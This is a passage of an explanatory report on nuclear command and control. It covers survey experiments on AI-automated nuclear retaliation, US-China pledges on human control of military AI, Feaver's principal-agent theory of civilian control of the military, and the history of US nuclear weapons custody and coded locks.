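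Three survey experiments tested the idea using a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia. President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO if it attacks Russian forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version Putin would order the strike, and in the other an AI system would launch it automatically once Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. Both versions stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the arrangement.

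The first experiment, in September 2023, randomly assigned 800 members of the British public to these versions. With automation, the average estimate of the chance that Russia would carry out its threat was 12.3 percentage points higher. The share who strongly opposed defying Putin rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. People also put the chance of accidental nuclear use about 13 points higher.

In February 2024 the researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people and milder wording, which no longer stated explicitly that a computer would make the final decision. Most of the results replicated, but the effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

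The third experiment, in October 2024, involved 117 British members of parliament. Because the group was small, each MP saw both versions, in random order. Support for defying Putin was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated, a net change of roughly ten people. But the MPs put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at about 39 percent in both versions, and did not rate accidents as significantly more likely under automation.

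This last result fits poorly with the theory that automation works by making threats more believable, because the politicians became more cautious without finding the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. Politicians who saw the two versions side by side may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

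A real government would also have trouble proving that it had automated anything, whereas the survey told people that the system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that no state would show an enemy its source code and that every state would have a reason to bluff, but they argue that even a modest chance that the system is real might be enough to frighten an opponent.

The effects were also limited. In the first experiment, support for defying Putin ranged from 42 to 47 percent across the different versions. A survey about an imaginary war is weak evidence of what a cabinet would do in a real one, where it could bargain, consult allies or look for ways to disable the system. The experiments give some reason to think that automation can strengthen a threat, but no reason to think that a government would gain enough to justify the risk. Such a system could start a nuclear war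 by mistaking an exercise for an attack, which is part of why it is frightening.

Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries not to build such systems, and think most leaders would be unwilling to. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States needs its own dead hand because new weapons leave so little time to respond. States that doubt their forces could survive a first strike are probably the most tempted to automate retaliation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states with more confidence in their ability to retaliate are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. If so, better-protected forces and better communications would reduce the demand for automation.

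### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of a White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. It was the first such agreement between the two countries, and followed months in which China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The agreement is not a treaty and provides no way to check whether either side complies.

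The next month the United States adopted a related policy in section 1638 of its defence authorization act for 2025. Under this policy, the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of messages from commanders and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. The policy applies most clearly after the president has decided, and it does not prohibit AI from providing the warning or advice on which the president relies.

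Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The reported remarks do not mention nuclear weapons specifically. The written Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi only as wanting AI to stay under human control, without mentioning military use. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

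Their September summit in Washington had produced written commitments, but these were about communication. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

A promise that a human will be "involved" is weaker than a promise of human control. Perimeter would satisfy the weaker promise if a few officers in a bunker only carried out the last steps. Britain and France have also made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia has not. They favour a binding agreement among more nuclear powers, but concede that compliance might be impossible to verify.

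## The agency theory of civilian control

A promise of human control over nuclear weapons does not specify which humans have control. Soldiers handle the weapons in most nuclear states, but in democracies elected civilians claim the right to decide on their use. Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, described the general problem that a country wants a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask, yet subordinate enough to do "only what civilians authorize them to do". The always/never dilemma has the same form, but concerns nuclear weapons instead of the whole military.

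*A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) describes two extreme failures, in which a military is so weak that it collapses in battle or so powerful that it overthrows the government. A military can also fail less dramatically by draining the country's resources, drawing it into unwanted wars or quietly following its own preferences. The United States has never had a coup, so Feaver concentrates on who really decides everyday questions about budgets, strategy and the use of force. He starts from the principle that in a democracy "civilians have the right to be wrong", even when officers know more.

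### Professionalism as the answer

The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the best-known answer in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He argued that officers form a profession, with special expertise, their own standards and a duty to protect society. Civilians should let them run military affairs, and in return officers should stay out of politics and carry out civilian policy. Huntington expected this arrangement, which he called "objective control", to keep the military politically weak but effective in battle. He thought the alternative, "subjective control", in which civilians draw the military into politics, made it fight worse.

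The sociologist Morris Janowitz disagreed with Huntington about separating soldiers from society. In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), he argued that the line between war and peace was blurring, so officers needed political awareness and had to absorb many of their society's values. Feaver was interested in how civilians control the military from day to day, and he saw little difference between the two on that question. Both relied on officers' professional commitment to obey.

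Huntington's claim that professional officers obey because they are professional is close to circular, since he defined a highly professional officer corps partly by its readiness to carry out the wishes of any legitimate civilian government. *Agency Theory*, an assessment of Feaver's ideas for African democracies, suggests that Huntington can avoid this problem if officers obey in exchange for autonomy. But then they obey because they get something in return, which is much closer to Feaver's own approach.

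Huntington also predicted, wrongly, that a liberal United States could not sustain the forces it needed against the Soviet Union unless American society became more conservative. Feaver points out that the country instead became more individualistic during the Cold War, as the civil rights movement grew and courts protected more individual rights. *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens, 2003) summarises Feaver's finding that civilians habitually intruded into military affairs while the officer corps became more politicised. The United States still prevailed without the kind of control that Huntington considered necessary.

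Eliot Cohen's study of wartime leaders gives another reason to doubt that civilian interference makes militaries fight worse. Abraham Lincoln and Winston Churchill involved themselves deeply in military operations and won their wars. Blankshain cautions that Cohen chose cases in which interference worked. These cases show that interference can help, but not how often it does.

### Working and shirking

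*Armed Servants* (Feaver, 2003) explains civilian control through the principal-agent relationship between civilians and the military rather than through professionalism. Economists developed this framework for cases such as an employer who cannot always see whether an employee is working. They usually assume that the employee wants to work less, which fits the military badly because a general may work day and night on something that civilians do not want.

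Feaver therefore calls a military "working" when it does what civilians want, in the way they want it, and "shirking" when it follows its own preferences instead. He divides what civilians want into two sets of goals. The functional goals concern the task:

- The military does what civilians have asked, including how they asked for it to be done.
- It makes a full effort.
- It is reasonably competent to do the task.

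The relational goals concern who is in charge:

- Civilians make the important decisions, in substance as well as in name.
- Civilians also decide which decisions they will leave to the military.
- The military does nothing that would undermine civilian control in the long run, even while it carries out its orders.

In agency theory, even a hard-working military is shirking if it pursues its own preferences instead of doing what civilians asked. Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, mentions that civilians once told the US Air Force to plan a bombing campaign that would slow a Soviet advance across Europe. The Air Force planned attacks on the Soviet Union instead, because it preferred strategic bombing.

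The military can violate the relational goals even when nobody disobeys an order. After the Vietnam War, the American military reorganised itself to depend more on reservists. This made it difficult for a president to fight a large war without calling them up, which would require broad public support. Sulmasy and Yoo (2007), in *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military*, cite this as Feaver's example of officers managing circumstances to narrow civilians' choices. The reorganisation limited a decision that belonged to civilians, even if one might welcome the result.

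Shirking need not be deliberate either. Swain (2014), in *About Face*, reports that Feaver's 1998 definition included incompetence, as well as insolence and carrying out orders in a way that weakens civilians' later choices. Honest advice is not shirking, even if it is unwelcome or changes the president's mind, but exaggerating the likely casualties to prevent an operation is. Feaver prefers "foolish working" to "enlightened shirking". He wants officers to argue strenuously against a foolish plan and then carry it out faithfully.

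### Why officers might want something else

Civilians and officers usually agree that the country should be secure, but may disagree about how. Feaver assumes that the military has three kinds of preference. It favours policies that avoid needless risk to its members' lives and give it overwhelming superiority in battle, it wants autonomy, and it values honour, which can include pride in obeying civilians. The theory therefore includes Huntington's professional ethic as one influence among several.

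Civilians may care more about cost than the military does, or want a small operation for diplomatic reasons. Wood adds that each service has its own interests. During the Vietnam War, the Joint Chiefs recommended sending another 90,000 troops, but President Johnson wanted to keep the commitment small for electoral reasons. The head of the Marine Corps broke with the Joint Chiefs and offered a plan for only 5,000 more Marines, which Johnson accepted.

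### What civilians cannot see

Differences in preference matter more because civilians cannot see everything the military does. Economists call this problem hidden action, or moral hazard. A driver who knows nothing about cars has the same problem with a mechanic, who both recommends the repairs and profits from them. Similarly, the military advises on how many troops a mission needs and then receives the troops.

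Mental work is especially hard to observe. In Wood's comparison, a person can see at a glance whether somebody has changed a tyre, but not how much effort went into a war plan. Wars are also too rare to test most plans. During the Second World War, President Roosevelt did not learn how little staff work had gone into his chiefs' proposals until he saw British plans, which came with far more supporting studies.

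The size of the military makes responsibility hard to trace. Wood borrows an example from the economist Gordon Tullock, who imagined an organisation with ten levels, each of which carries out 90 percent of the orders it receives. If orders that fail at one level never reach the next, about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰) get through all ten. A president who sees a poor result therefore cannot easily tell whether the head of a service shirked or the order failed further down.

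Selecting officers creates a second information problem, known as adverse selection. Candidates for high command know their own attitudes better than civilians do and have an incentive to appear cooperative. Feaver thinks it at least plausible that a personality suited to battle also makes an officer a difficult subordinate. If so, a government that promotes only obedient officers may have a less effective military.

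### Six kinds of monitoring

Feaver lists six ways for civilians to find out what the military is doing or to leave it less room for shirking:

1. Civilians can limit what they delegate by setting strategy, operational plans or rules of engagement themselves.
2. They can offer incentives. A company can share its profits with employees, but a government has no profits to share with its military. It can instead offer autonomy, by watching officers less closely if they do as it asks.
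3. They can screen recruits and choose which officers to promote.
4. They can rely on "fire alarms", meaning outsiders such as journalists and think tanks who have their own reasons to watch the military and complain. Swain traces the term to a 1984 study by McCubbins and Schwartz of how Congress learns about problems in government agencies from its constituents.
5. They can send out "police patrols", such as audits, hearings and compulsory reports, which look for shirking before anybody complains.
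6. They can revoke authority. They might give a task to another agency, or take over part of it, such as planning an operation.

The last of these is the most intrusive. Intrusive monitoring means overseeing how the military does its job. This makes shirking easier to detect, but it takes up civilians' time and can waste the expertise that made delegation worthwhile. It can also discourage frank advice. Blankshain summarises research by Risa Brooks, which found that tight civilian oversight of planning for the 2003 invasion of Iraq cut short discussion between civilians and officers and narrowed the range of views that leaders heard.

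In *More Is Not Always Better*, Harnly (2021) describes autonomy as the reward for working and its loss as the punishment for shirking. But a government that rewards good behaviour by monitoring less closely will also find it harder to notice if that behaviour changes.

Rivalry between the armed services can work as a fire alarm, since each service has reason to expose the others' exaggerations. Sulmasy and Yoo treat this rivalry as a separate kind of check. The Marine Corps plan for Vietnam gave Johnson an alternative that the other chiefs had not offered. But the Marines had an interest in getting the mission, so their smaller plan did not prove that the larger one was inflated. Wood argues that rivalry is most informative when services do the same job, because civilians can then compare their results. But American law and agreements between the services mostly keep their jobs separate.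 Under one such agreement, the Army gave up fixed-wing aircraft and the Air Force promised to support troops on the ground.

### Five kinds of punishment

Civilians who discover shirking have several possible responses, which Feaver groups into five kinds:

1. They can monitor more intrusively, which costs officers some of their autonomy.
2. They can cut budgets or withdraw privileges. This suits a military that has exaggerated a threat to get more money.
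3. They can remove officers from the service, or make them retire at a lower rank with less money.
4. They can use military justice, which can dismiss or imprison offenders.
5. They can act outside formal legal procedures. A president might rebuke an adviser in private or stop seeing him. At the far end of this category are Stalin's purges of the 1930s, in which the Soviet regime shot thousands of officers.

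Feaver also considered whether defeat in war might count as a punishment for bad relations between civilians and the military. He decided that wars were too rare for this to influence behaviour much.

Most principal-agent theories assume that punishment follows automatically once the principal discovers shirking. Feaver drops this assumption, which is perhaps his most important change to the framework. A weak president may not dare to punish a popular general, and in some countries attempts to punish officers have set off coups. Feaver therefore confines the theory to countries where the military accepts that civilians have the right to punish it. *Agency Theory* argues that this is too cautious because a government with little power over its own army may get help from its neighbours, as when southern African states intervened in Lesotho in 1998 after a suspected coup. Such help may deter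 a coup, but it is much less likely to prevent exaggerated estimates or slow obedience.

### The game

Feaver presents civilian control as a game in which each side anticipates what the other will do. In simplified form it has four steps:

1. Civilians choose how intrusively to monitor.
2. The military works or shirks.
3. If it shirks, civilians may or may not detect this.
4. If they detect it, they may or may not punish the military.

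Let *g* be what the military gains by shirking instead of working. Let *d* be the chance that civilians detect shirking, *q* the chance that they punish it if they detect it, and *L* the military's loss if they do. Shirking then brings a gain of *g* and an expected loss of *d* × *q* × *L*. The military works when

*d* × *q* × *L* ≥ *g*.

Sulmasy and Yoo, citing Feaver, state the same condition in words. The two probabilities are the military's own expectations, so a government that intends to punish shirking gains nothing from that intention until officers believe it will.

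Suppose, for example, that the military gains 4 from shirking and loses 10 if punished. The product of *d* and *q* must then be at least 0.4 to deter shirking.

| Chance of punishment if detected | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 40% | 100% |
| 30% | Impossible |

If officers expect punishment half the time, civilians must detect 80 percent of shirking. If officers expect it only 30 percent of the time, even perfect monitoring fails, because the expected loss is at most 1 × 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is less than the gain of 4. Civilians would then have to make punishment more likely or more severe, or reduce the gain from shirking. A detection rate of 67 percent would be sufficient if they doubled the loss to 20 or halved the gain to 2, perhaps by promoting officers who agree with the policy.

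This version leaves out mistaken punishment, which weakens the incentive to work. Suppose that civilians punish a working military 10 percent of the time because they mistake bad luck for shirking. Working then has an expected cost of 1, and the condition becomes

*d* × *q* × *L* − 1 ≥ *g*.

If detected shirking has a 50 percent chance of being punished, civilians would have to detect all of it instead of 80 percent. Monitoring therefore has to distinguish shirking from honest failure. Tullock's example of a ten-level organisation shows that this is difficult.

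Presumably few officers make such calculations. Feaver and Kohn (2021) write in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* that most generals and admirals support civilian control but have thought little about how it works. The theory can still be useful if officers respond to what happened to colleagues who defied civilians, much as drivers slow down where they have seen police.

### How much monitoring civilians choose

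Civilians have to decide whether more intrusive monitoring is worth its drawbacks. Suppose that light monitoring detects 30 percent of shirking and intrusive monitoring detects 90 percent, that civilians punish half of the shirking they detect, and that the military loses 10 units when punished. The military's expected loss from shirking is then 1.5 units under light monitoring and 4.5 under intrusive monitoring.

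If the military would gain only 1 by shirking, it works whether or not civilians monitor it intrusively, so they do not need to. If it would gain 4, it works only under intrusive monitoring, which civilians should choose if obedience matters more to them than the extra burden. If it would gain 6, it shirks either way. Civilians might still monitor it intrusively, because discovering shirking early lets them overrule the military or repair some of the damage, but only if the burden is fairly small.

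The game can therefore end in four ways:

| | Military works | Military shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Light monitoring | Both sides want much the same thing, or officers greatly fear punishment | Close monitoring would cost civilians more than it is worth |
| Intrusive monitoring | Officers obey because they expect civilians to catch and punish them | Civilians can see the shirking, but officers do not expect enough punishment |

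Huntington's objective control resembles the case in which civilians monitor lightly and the military works rather than shirks. Feaver allows for this outcome but does not expect professionalism alone to produce it.

Punishment, the last step of the game, cannot undo the military's shirking, and a president who punishes may lose votes or an able commander. A president who thinks only about the present dispute may therefore choose not to punish, and officers who foresee this will not fear punishment. The main reason to punish is to influence what other officers will expect later, and Feaver's account of the Cold War depends heavily on one such case.

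### The Cold War

General Douglas MacArthur commanded American forces in the Korean War. After China intervened in late 1950, he wanted to extend the war into China, but President Truman decided to limit the fighting to Korea. MacArthur kept contradicting this policy in public, and Truman dismissed him. Yoo (2009), in *Administration of War*, stresses that MacArthur was not plotting to overthrow the government. He wanted freedom to pursue his own policy, which makes his case a good example of shirking without a coup.

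MacArthur came home to cheering crowds. In a speech to the Massachusetts legislature, he rejected the idea that soldiers owe their primary loyalty to "those who temporarily exercise the authority of the Executive Branch". Truman was unpopular and had much to lose by dismissing a national hero, so the dismissal was a powerful signal to less famous officers that they could hardly expect to escape the same punishment for similar conduct.

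According to Owens, Feaver argues that civilians and officers wanted quite different things during the Cold War, but that the military mostly worked. Intrusive monitoring was fairly easy, so civilians did a lot of it, and after MacArthur's dismissal officers thought punishment likely. In the earlier example, raising the expected chance of punishment from 30 to 50 percent would be enough to make close monitoring effective.

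The general pattern fits the theory. Yoo finds that civil-military relations continued with few problems after 1951, although the Vietnam War strained them and Kennedy's officials worried during the Cuban missile crisis that the military might start a war without authorization. The theory's explanation for this pattern is harder to establish. One dismissal is weak evidence of what officers expected for the next forty years, and nobody measured their expectations. Officers might also have obeyed out of professional honour, as Huntington thought, or shirked in ways that civilians never discovered.

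### The 1990s

Civil-military relations became much worse around the end of the Cold War. In 1992 General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, publicly opposed military intervention in Bosnia while civilians were still debating it. When President Clinton took office in 1993 and tried to end the ban on openly gay people in the armed forces, the chiefs objected strongly. The military lobbied Congress to put the ban into law, and newspapers received leaks about mass resignations. Within months Clinton settled for the "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" compromise. Sulmasy and Yoo also mention apparently inflated estimates of what operations in Somalia and Haiti would require.

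Feaver's explanation is that civilians were monitoring intrusively but the military shirked anyway. He points to changes in all three parts of the calculation:

- Monitoring became cheaper. Sulmasy and Yoo note that better communications gave officials in Washington far more information about operations as they happened. During the Kosovo war of 1999, civilians even chose bombing targets.
- Officers expected less punishment. Clinton was in a weak position because of questions about whether he had avoided the Vietnam draft. Powell was popular and politically skilled, and held an office that the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 had made more powerful.
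- The preferences of civilian and military leaders moved further apart, which increased the gain from shirking.

Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare Powell's resistance to Clinton with MacArthur's resistance to Truman. They see little doubt that both generals were insubordinate, but only Truman punished his. This contrast supports Feaver's decision to treat punishment as uncertain.

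Disagreement between the president and Congress can also make punishment less likely, because one branch may protect officers who defy the other. But division does not always help the military. Harnly describes the Air Force's attempt, beginning in 2013, to retire the A-10, a ground-attack aircraft. President Obama supported the Air Force, but Congress controlled the money and forbade the retirement, which left the service with less freedom. Comparing this with the 1993 case suggests that it matters which branch takes the military's side, since in 1993 the military wanted a law and Congress had the power to pass one.

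A divided principal also makes shirking harder to identify. Sulmasy and Yoo accuse military lawyers of shirking by telling Congress they objected to the Bush administration's detainee policies. Yoo had been a Justice Department lawyer in that administration. But Congress is also part of the civilian government, so an officer who testifies honestly to it could be working for one principal while obstructing the other.

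The facts of the 1990s fit Feaver's theory, but several things changed at once, so the outcome alone does not show which change led the military to shirk. In the example, the military gains 4 by shirking and loses 10 if punished. If better communications raise detection to 95 percent but the chance of punishment falls to 30 percent, the expected loss is only 2.85, and the military shirks. If detection is 95 percent and the chance of punishment stays at 50 percent, but the gain from shirking rises to 6, the expected loss is 4.75, and the military shirks again. Clinton's weakness cannot be the complete explanation, because Powell published his arguments against intervening in Bosnia before Clinton was elected.

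Even the amount of monitoring is open to dispute. Owens reports Feaver's conclusion that civilians monitored intrusively in the 1990s, but writes that there was "practically no civilian oversight" under Clinton. He may mean that Clinton's officials watched the military but rarely corrected it. In Feaver's terms, failing to monitor and failing to punish are different problems with different remedies, since closer monitoring would not have helped a president who could not punish.

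Michael Desch offers a rival explanation in *Civilian Control of the Military* (1999). He argues that control is weakest when a country faces little external threat, so the end of the Cold War made trouble likely under any president. He observes that civilian control weakened in Russia at about the same time. Clinton's draft record and the Goldwater-Nichols Act cannot explain that. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the loss of a common enemy could have made civilian and military preferences diverge. Russia's political and economic upheaval could also have weakened civilian control there, regardless of the external threat.

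Better monitoring may also change how officers resist civilian control. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, expect officers who see their autonomy disappearing to bargain more, tacitly, over the resources the president will commit to a crisis. An officer who can no longer depart from an order unnoticed can still try to influence it beforehand. Civilians would then have to judge whether a request for more troops reflected honest military advice, which is much harder than checking whether an aircraft bombed the right target.

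## How the agency theory fares on nuclear custody, locks and war plans

Feaver traced the custody of American nuclear weapons in *Guarding the Guardians* eleven years before he published *Armed Servants*. He did not, then, choose the case to test his later theory, though the case may well have shaped it. Presidents care enough about nuclear weapons to monitor the military closely, but secrecy and technical detail make that difficult, and no nuclear war has tested the arrangements for controlling the weapons.

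The table describes four disputes in the theory's terms.

| Dispute | What civilians wanted | What the military preferred | What civilians could see | Penalty officers could expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody, 1946–1967 | Bombs in civilian hands in peacetime | Bombs in its own hands, near its aircraft | A great deal at first, when there were few bombs and sites | The president could refuse further transfers |
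| Allied aircraft on alert, 1960 | American possession until war began | Bombs already loaded | Little, unless they visited the bases | Congress could change the law or withhold money |
| Coded locks, from 1962 | No use without a code from above | No locks that might delay weapons in American hands | Whether a lock was there, but not always who had the code | Less autonomy, or dismissal for open defiance |
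| The war plan, from 1960 | Smaller attacks and more choices | A large attack prepared in advance | Mostly what the planners showed them | Very little, since defiance was hard to prove |

Civilians were divided. The secretary of defense often argued for what the services wanted, and Congress sometimes disagreed with the president.

### Who should hold the bombs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of nuclear weapons to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), an agency run by five civilians. The president could order the AEC to hand weapons to the armed forces. The army transferred its whole stockpile to the AEC in the last weeks of 1946. This was an example of revoking authority, the most intrusive kind of monitoring in Feaver's theory.

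The services soon asked for the bombs back. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), gives both sides' arguments. The military argued that it would need the bombs immediately in an emergency, and that the people who would use a bomb in battle needed experience handling, assembling and repairing it. It also wanted a single chain of command, because a task with "two masters" could fail through confusion alone.

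David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, replied that only the president could change the arrangement. Norris Bradbury, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the bombs were too complicated for the military to look after and needed constant inspection by people skilled enough to notice possible improvements. Both sides were appealing partly to "always", because the military said civilian custody would make the bombs slow to use and Bradbury said military custody would make them less reliable.

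Civilian custody did little at first to meet the "always" requirement. In April 1947 Truman was shocked to learn that the country had only about 13 bombs, that none was assembled, and that no competent teams were available to assemble them. But the commission had held the bombs for only about three months and had inherited most of the problem.

Truman had to rule on the dispute during the Berlin crisis of 1948. He sent bombers to Europe, but their bombs stayed in the United States. On 21 July Defense Secretary James Forrestal formally asked him to transfer the stockpile. Truman refused, and three days later he publicly called custody "the proper function of the civil authorities". According to Forrestal's diary, Truman had said privately that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb.

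Who held the bombs and who could authorise their use were separate questions, and neither was fully settled. According to a book extract in CrimeReads, Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might authorise the use of atomic bombs themselves. Whatever the policy on authority, the military could not use the bombs without a transfer as long as the Atomic Energy Commission held them.

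In Feaver's terms, the services were "working" during this dispute. They argued hard through official channels and accepted the president's decision. They also worked with the commission to train people to take over the bombs in case he changed his mind.

### How civilian custody wore away

By 1950 military teams were already doing most of the work of inspecting, maintaining and guarding the bombs. The commission supervised them but had too few staff to manage without them. At one storage site, code-named Baker, the commission had eleven people and the military about 500. The eleven civilians could have reported a seizure of the bombs but could hardly have prevented one.

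Presidents then transferred custody in stages:

- **1950:** Truman gave the military 90 bomb assemblies without nuclear cores for training, and later sent others to Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers.
- **April 1951:** He transferred a small number of nuclear cores, which went to Guam in June.
- **September 1952:** He approved the principle that the Defense Department should hold all weapons overseas, and as many at home as it needed for readiness.
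- **June 1953:** Eisenhower allowed the military to keep a core for each assembly at overseas sites where the United States needed no other country's consent.
- **August 1955:** He approved many more transfers, but left weapons above 600 kilotons in the commission's custody.
- **February 1959:** He transferred those larger weapons too, except for a reserve.
- **March 1967:** The two agencies agreed on the transfer of all remaining finished weapons.

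The transfer of April 1951 came five days before Truman dismissed MacArthur. Truman made the head of the Air Force, General Hoyt Vandenberg, his personal representative for the custody of these weapons. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that he wanted officers he trusted to hold them. The Joint Chiefs did not take everything they could get, since at about the same time they rejected as "untimely" a proposal to send enough cores overseas to match all the assemblies already there.

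The 1955 arrangement shows how monitoring can continue formally after it has stopped working. The commission posted civilian custodians at military bases to look after the larger weapons. The military complained that this slowed it down. For example, a bomber that left a threatened base without its core would have to land again before it could attack. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, added that a civilian on board a warship might reveal to an enemy that it carried nuclear weapons. By February 1957 the commission was using military officers as its custodians at all these sites, so the military was in effect monitoring itself.

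Under a 1956 agreement, all finished weapons still in the commission's custody would also pass to the military automatically if one of several senior commanders declared a defence emergency. The president did not have to approve the transfer at the time. Civilian custody would therefore have ended in the kind of crisis where it might have acted as a restraint. A 1960 revision left the decision to the Joint Chiefs or higher authority.

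In *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, Belk passed a commission paper to Kennedy's national security adviser. According to the paper, less than 10 percent of the stockpile would remain in civilian custody after the transfers planned for 1960 and 1961.

The theory plausibly explains this as a case of civilians monitoring less because monitoring had become far harder. In 1947 the commission looked after a few bombs at a few sites, but by 1959 the country had about 12,000 weapons, many of them overseas and on short alert. However, the Soviet bomb and the Korean War would have pushed any government in the same direction, even one that trusted its officers completely. The history is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't show that calculations about shirking drove the decisions.

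Orders could also change as they passed down the chain of command, without anyone defying them. In December 1954 Eisenhower wrote that he would decide the number of weapons in each transfer himself. But Wilson told the Joint Chiefs that they would need further approval only for later schedules, and nobody seems to have objected.

The most open delay of a presidential order came from civilians. In February 1961 the commission told Kennedy it would postpone Eisenhower's last transfer order so that he could review it. It feared further transfers were eroding civilian control. The Joint Chiefs protested, and officials considered the delay's effect on the war plan critical. Kennedy approved most of the order in May, but the commission released only a first batch of weapons until he clarified his wording. The commission told the president what it was doing, so the delay was more like forceful advice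 than concealed shirking, though any harm it did was to the "always" side of the dilemma.

### The inspection of 1960

By then the argument had moved to Europe. In 1957 the United States had offered to store warheads there for allied forces, though American law barred it from giving allies possession of them. NATO's military headquarters defined American custody as enough control over a weapon that nobody could take it without force. In 1960, allied aircraft began to stand on 15-minute alert with American bombs attached and an American custodian nearby.

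Congress had good reason to feel misled. In 1958 the Defense Department had assured it that nuclear components would stay separate from aircraft and missiles. NATO's commander decided on the new alert in January 1960, and it took effect in July. The law required the department to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy informed, but the committee complained that it had to find out for itself.

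In November and December 1960, Representative Chet Holifield and four colleagues inspected nuclear weapons sites with an AEC commissioner and weapons scientists. In a letter to Kennedy, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) reported visits to more than fifteen installations in eight countries and called the custody system "fictional". The inspection was what Feaver calls a police patrol, and Congress was better placed than most to carry one out. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*, a repost of a National Security Archive commentary, says that an earlier proposal by John Millar to inspect the sites had been refused.

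Holifield later described the visit at a closed hearing (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). One base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. He worried about sabotage, unstable allied governments and a "Colonel's Revolt", in which foreign officers might seize the weapons. Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, had suggested an electronic lock with a master control held by Americans. The inspectors recommended locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO Europe.

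Part of this was a disagreement about the law rather than shirking. The Defense and State Departments argued that the United States kept possession of a bomb as long as an American controlled the aircraft on the ground. Holifield accepted something close to this, but thought possession ended once the wheels left the runway. Senator Clinton Anderson, another leader of the committee, thought it ended as soon as the bomb was attached. Failing to tell the committee about the change is harder to excuse, because the committee could not dispute a practice it did not know about.

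### The order of June 1962 and its reception

Kennedy acted on the problem within weeks of receiving the report. FAS's *NSAM List* lists two orders dated 6 April 1961, one on securing weapons in Europe against unauthorised use and one on NATO's procedures for ordering their use. OpEdNews reports that one official at about that time was disturbed by the impression that units in the field would use their weapons "when and how they see fit".

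The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the order for locks and the advice behind it. Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, listed four things a lock might do, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. It could stop a mentally disturbed individual.
2. It could meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. It could stop American or allied forces from firing without authority in a crisis or a battle.
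4. It could make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought the existing locks would probably be decisive against the first danger and would deter the third. Full protection against the fourth would need a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. He left the legal question to others.

He also gave Kennedy five options. The narrowest, which would cost $2.9 million and take until June 1963, covered Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. The widest, which would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964, covered every weapon assigned to NATO, including those of American forces and those on aircraft carriers in European waters. Kennedy chose the widest on 6 June 1962.

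How much control the locks gave Washington depended on who held the codes, and Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold them. If the American officer beside the weapon had the codes, the weapon would be as ready to fire as before. A president could therefore install the locks and decide later how tightly to restrict the codes. But a civilian who checked only that a weapon had a lock would learn little about who could fire it.

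General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave the military's view at the closed hearing in September 1962. He accepted that locks were useful against misuse by other countries. He was much less willing to put them on weapons in American hands, because a nuclear explosion might destroy the headquarters that had the code. He warned that "we can be disarmed in effect" by a device developed too hastily.

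Holifield largely agreed with him. He said the order "went a little bit further than we had anticipated" because it covered weapons on American ships and in American custody. This is a little surprising, since his own inspectors had recommended locks on all weapons in NATO Europe, presumably including American ones. The order may have gone further than their recommendation mainly by covering ships.

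Lemnitzer's testimony was not shirking. He gave an honest and reasonable objection to a committee that had a legal right to hear it. Shirking would require a clear order that the military was able to carry out, and conduct that evaded it. The evidence about what happened next is mixed:

- **Locks in Europe came slowly.** In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the programme at the top of the queue. Officials might do this because somebody was dragging their feet, or because a new device needed scarce parts and engineers.
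- **The government put off a decision about Minuteman missiles.** In August 1963 the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed it until a feasibility report was ready. The military could not disobey an order that nobody had yet given.
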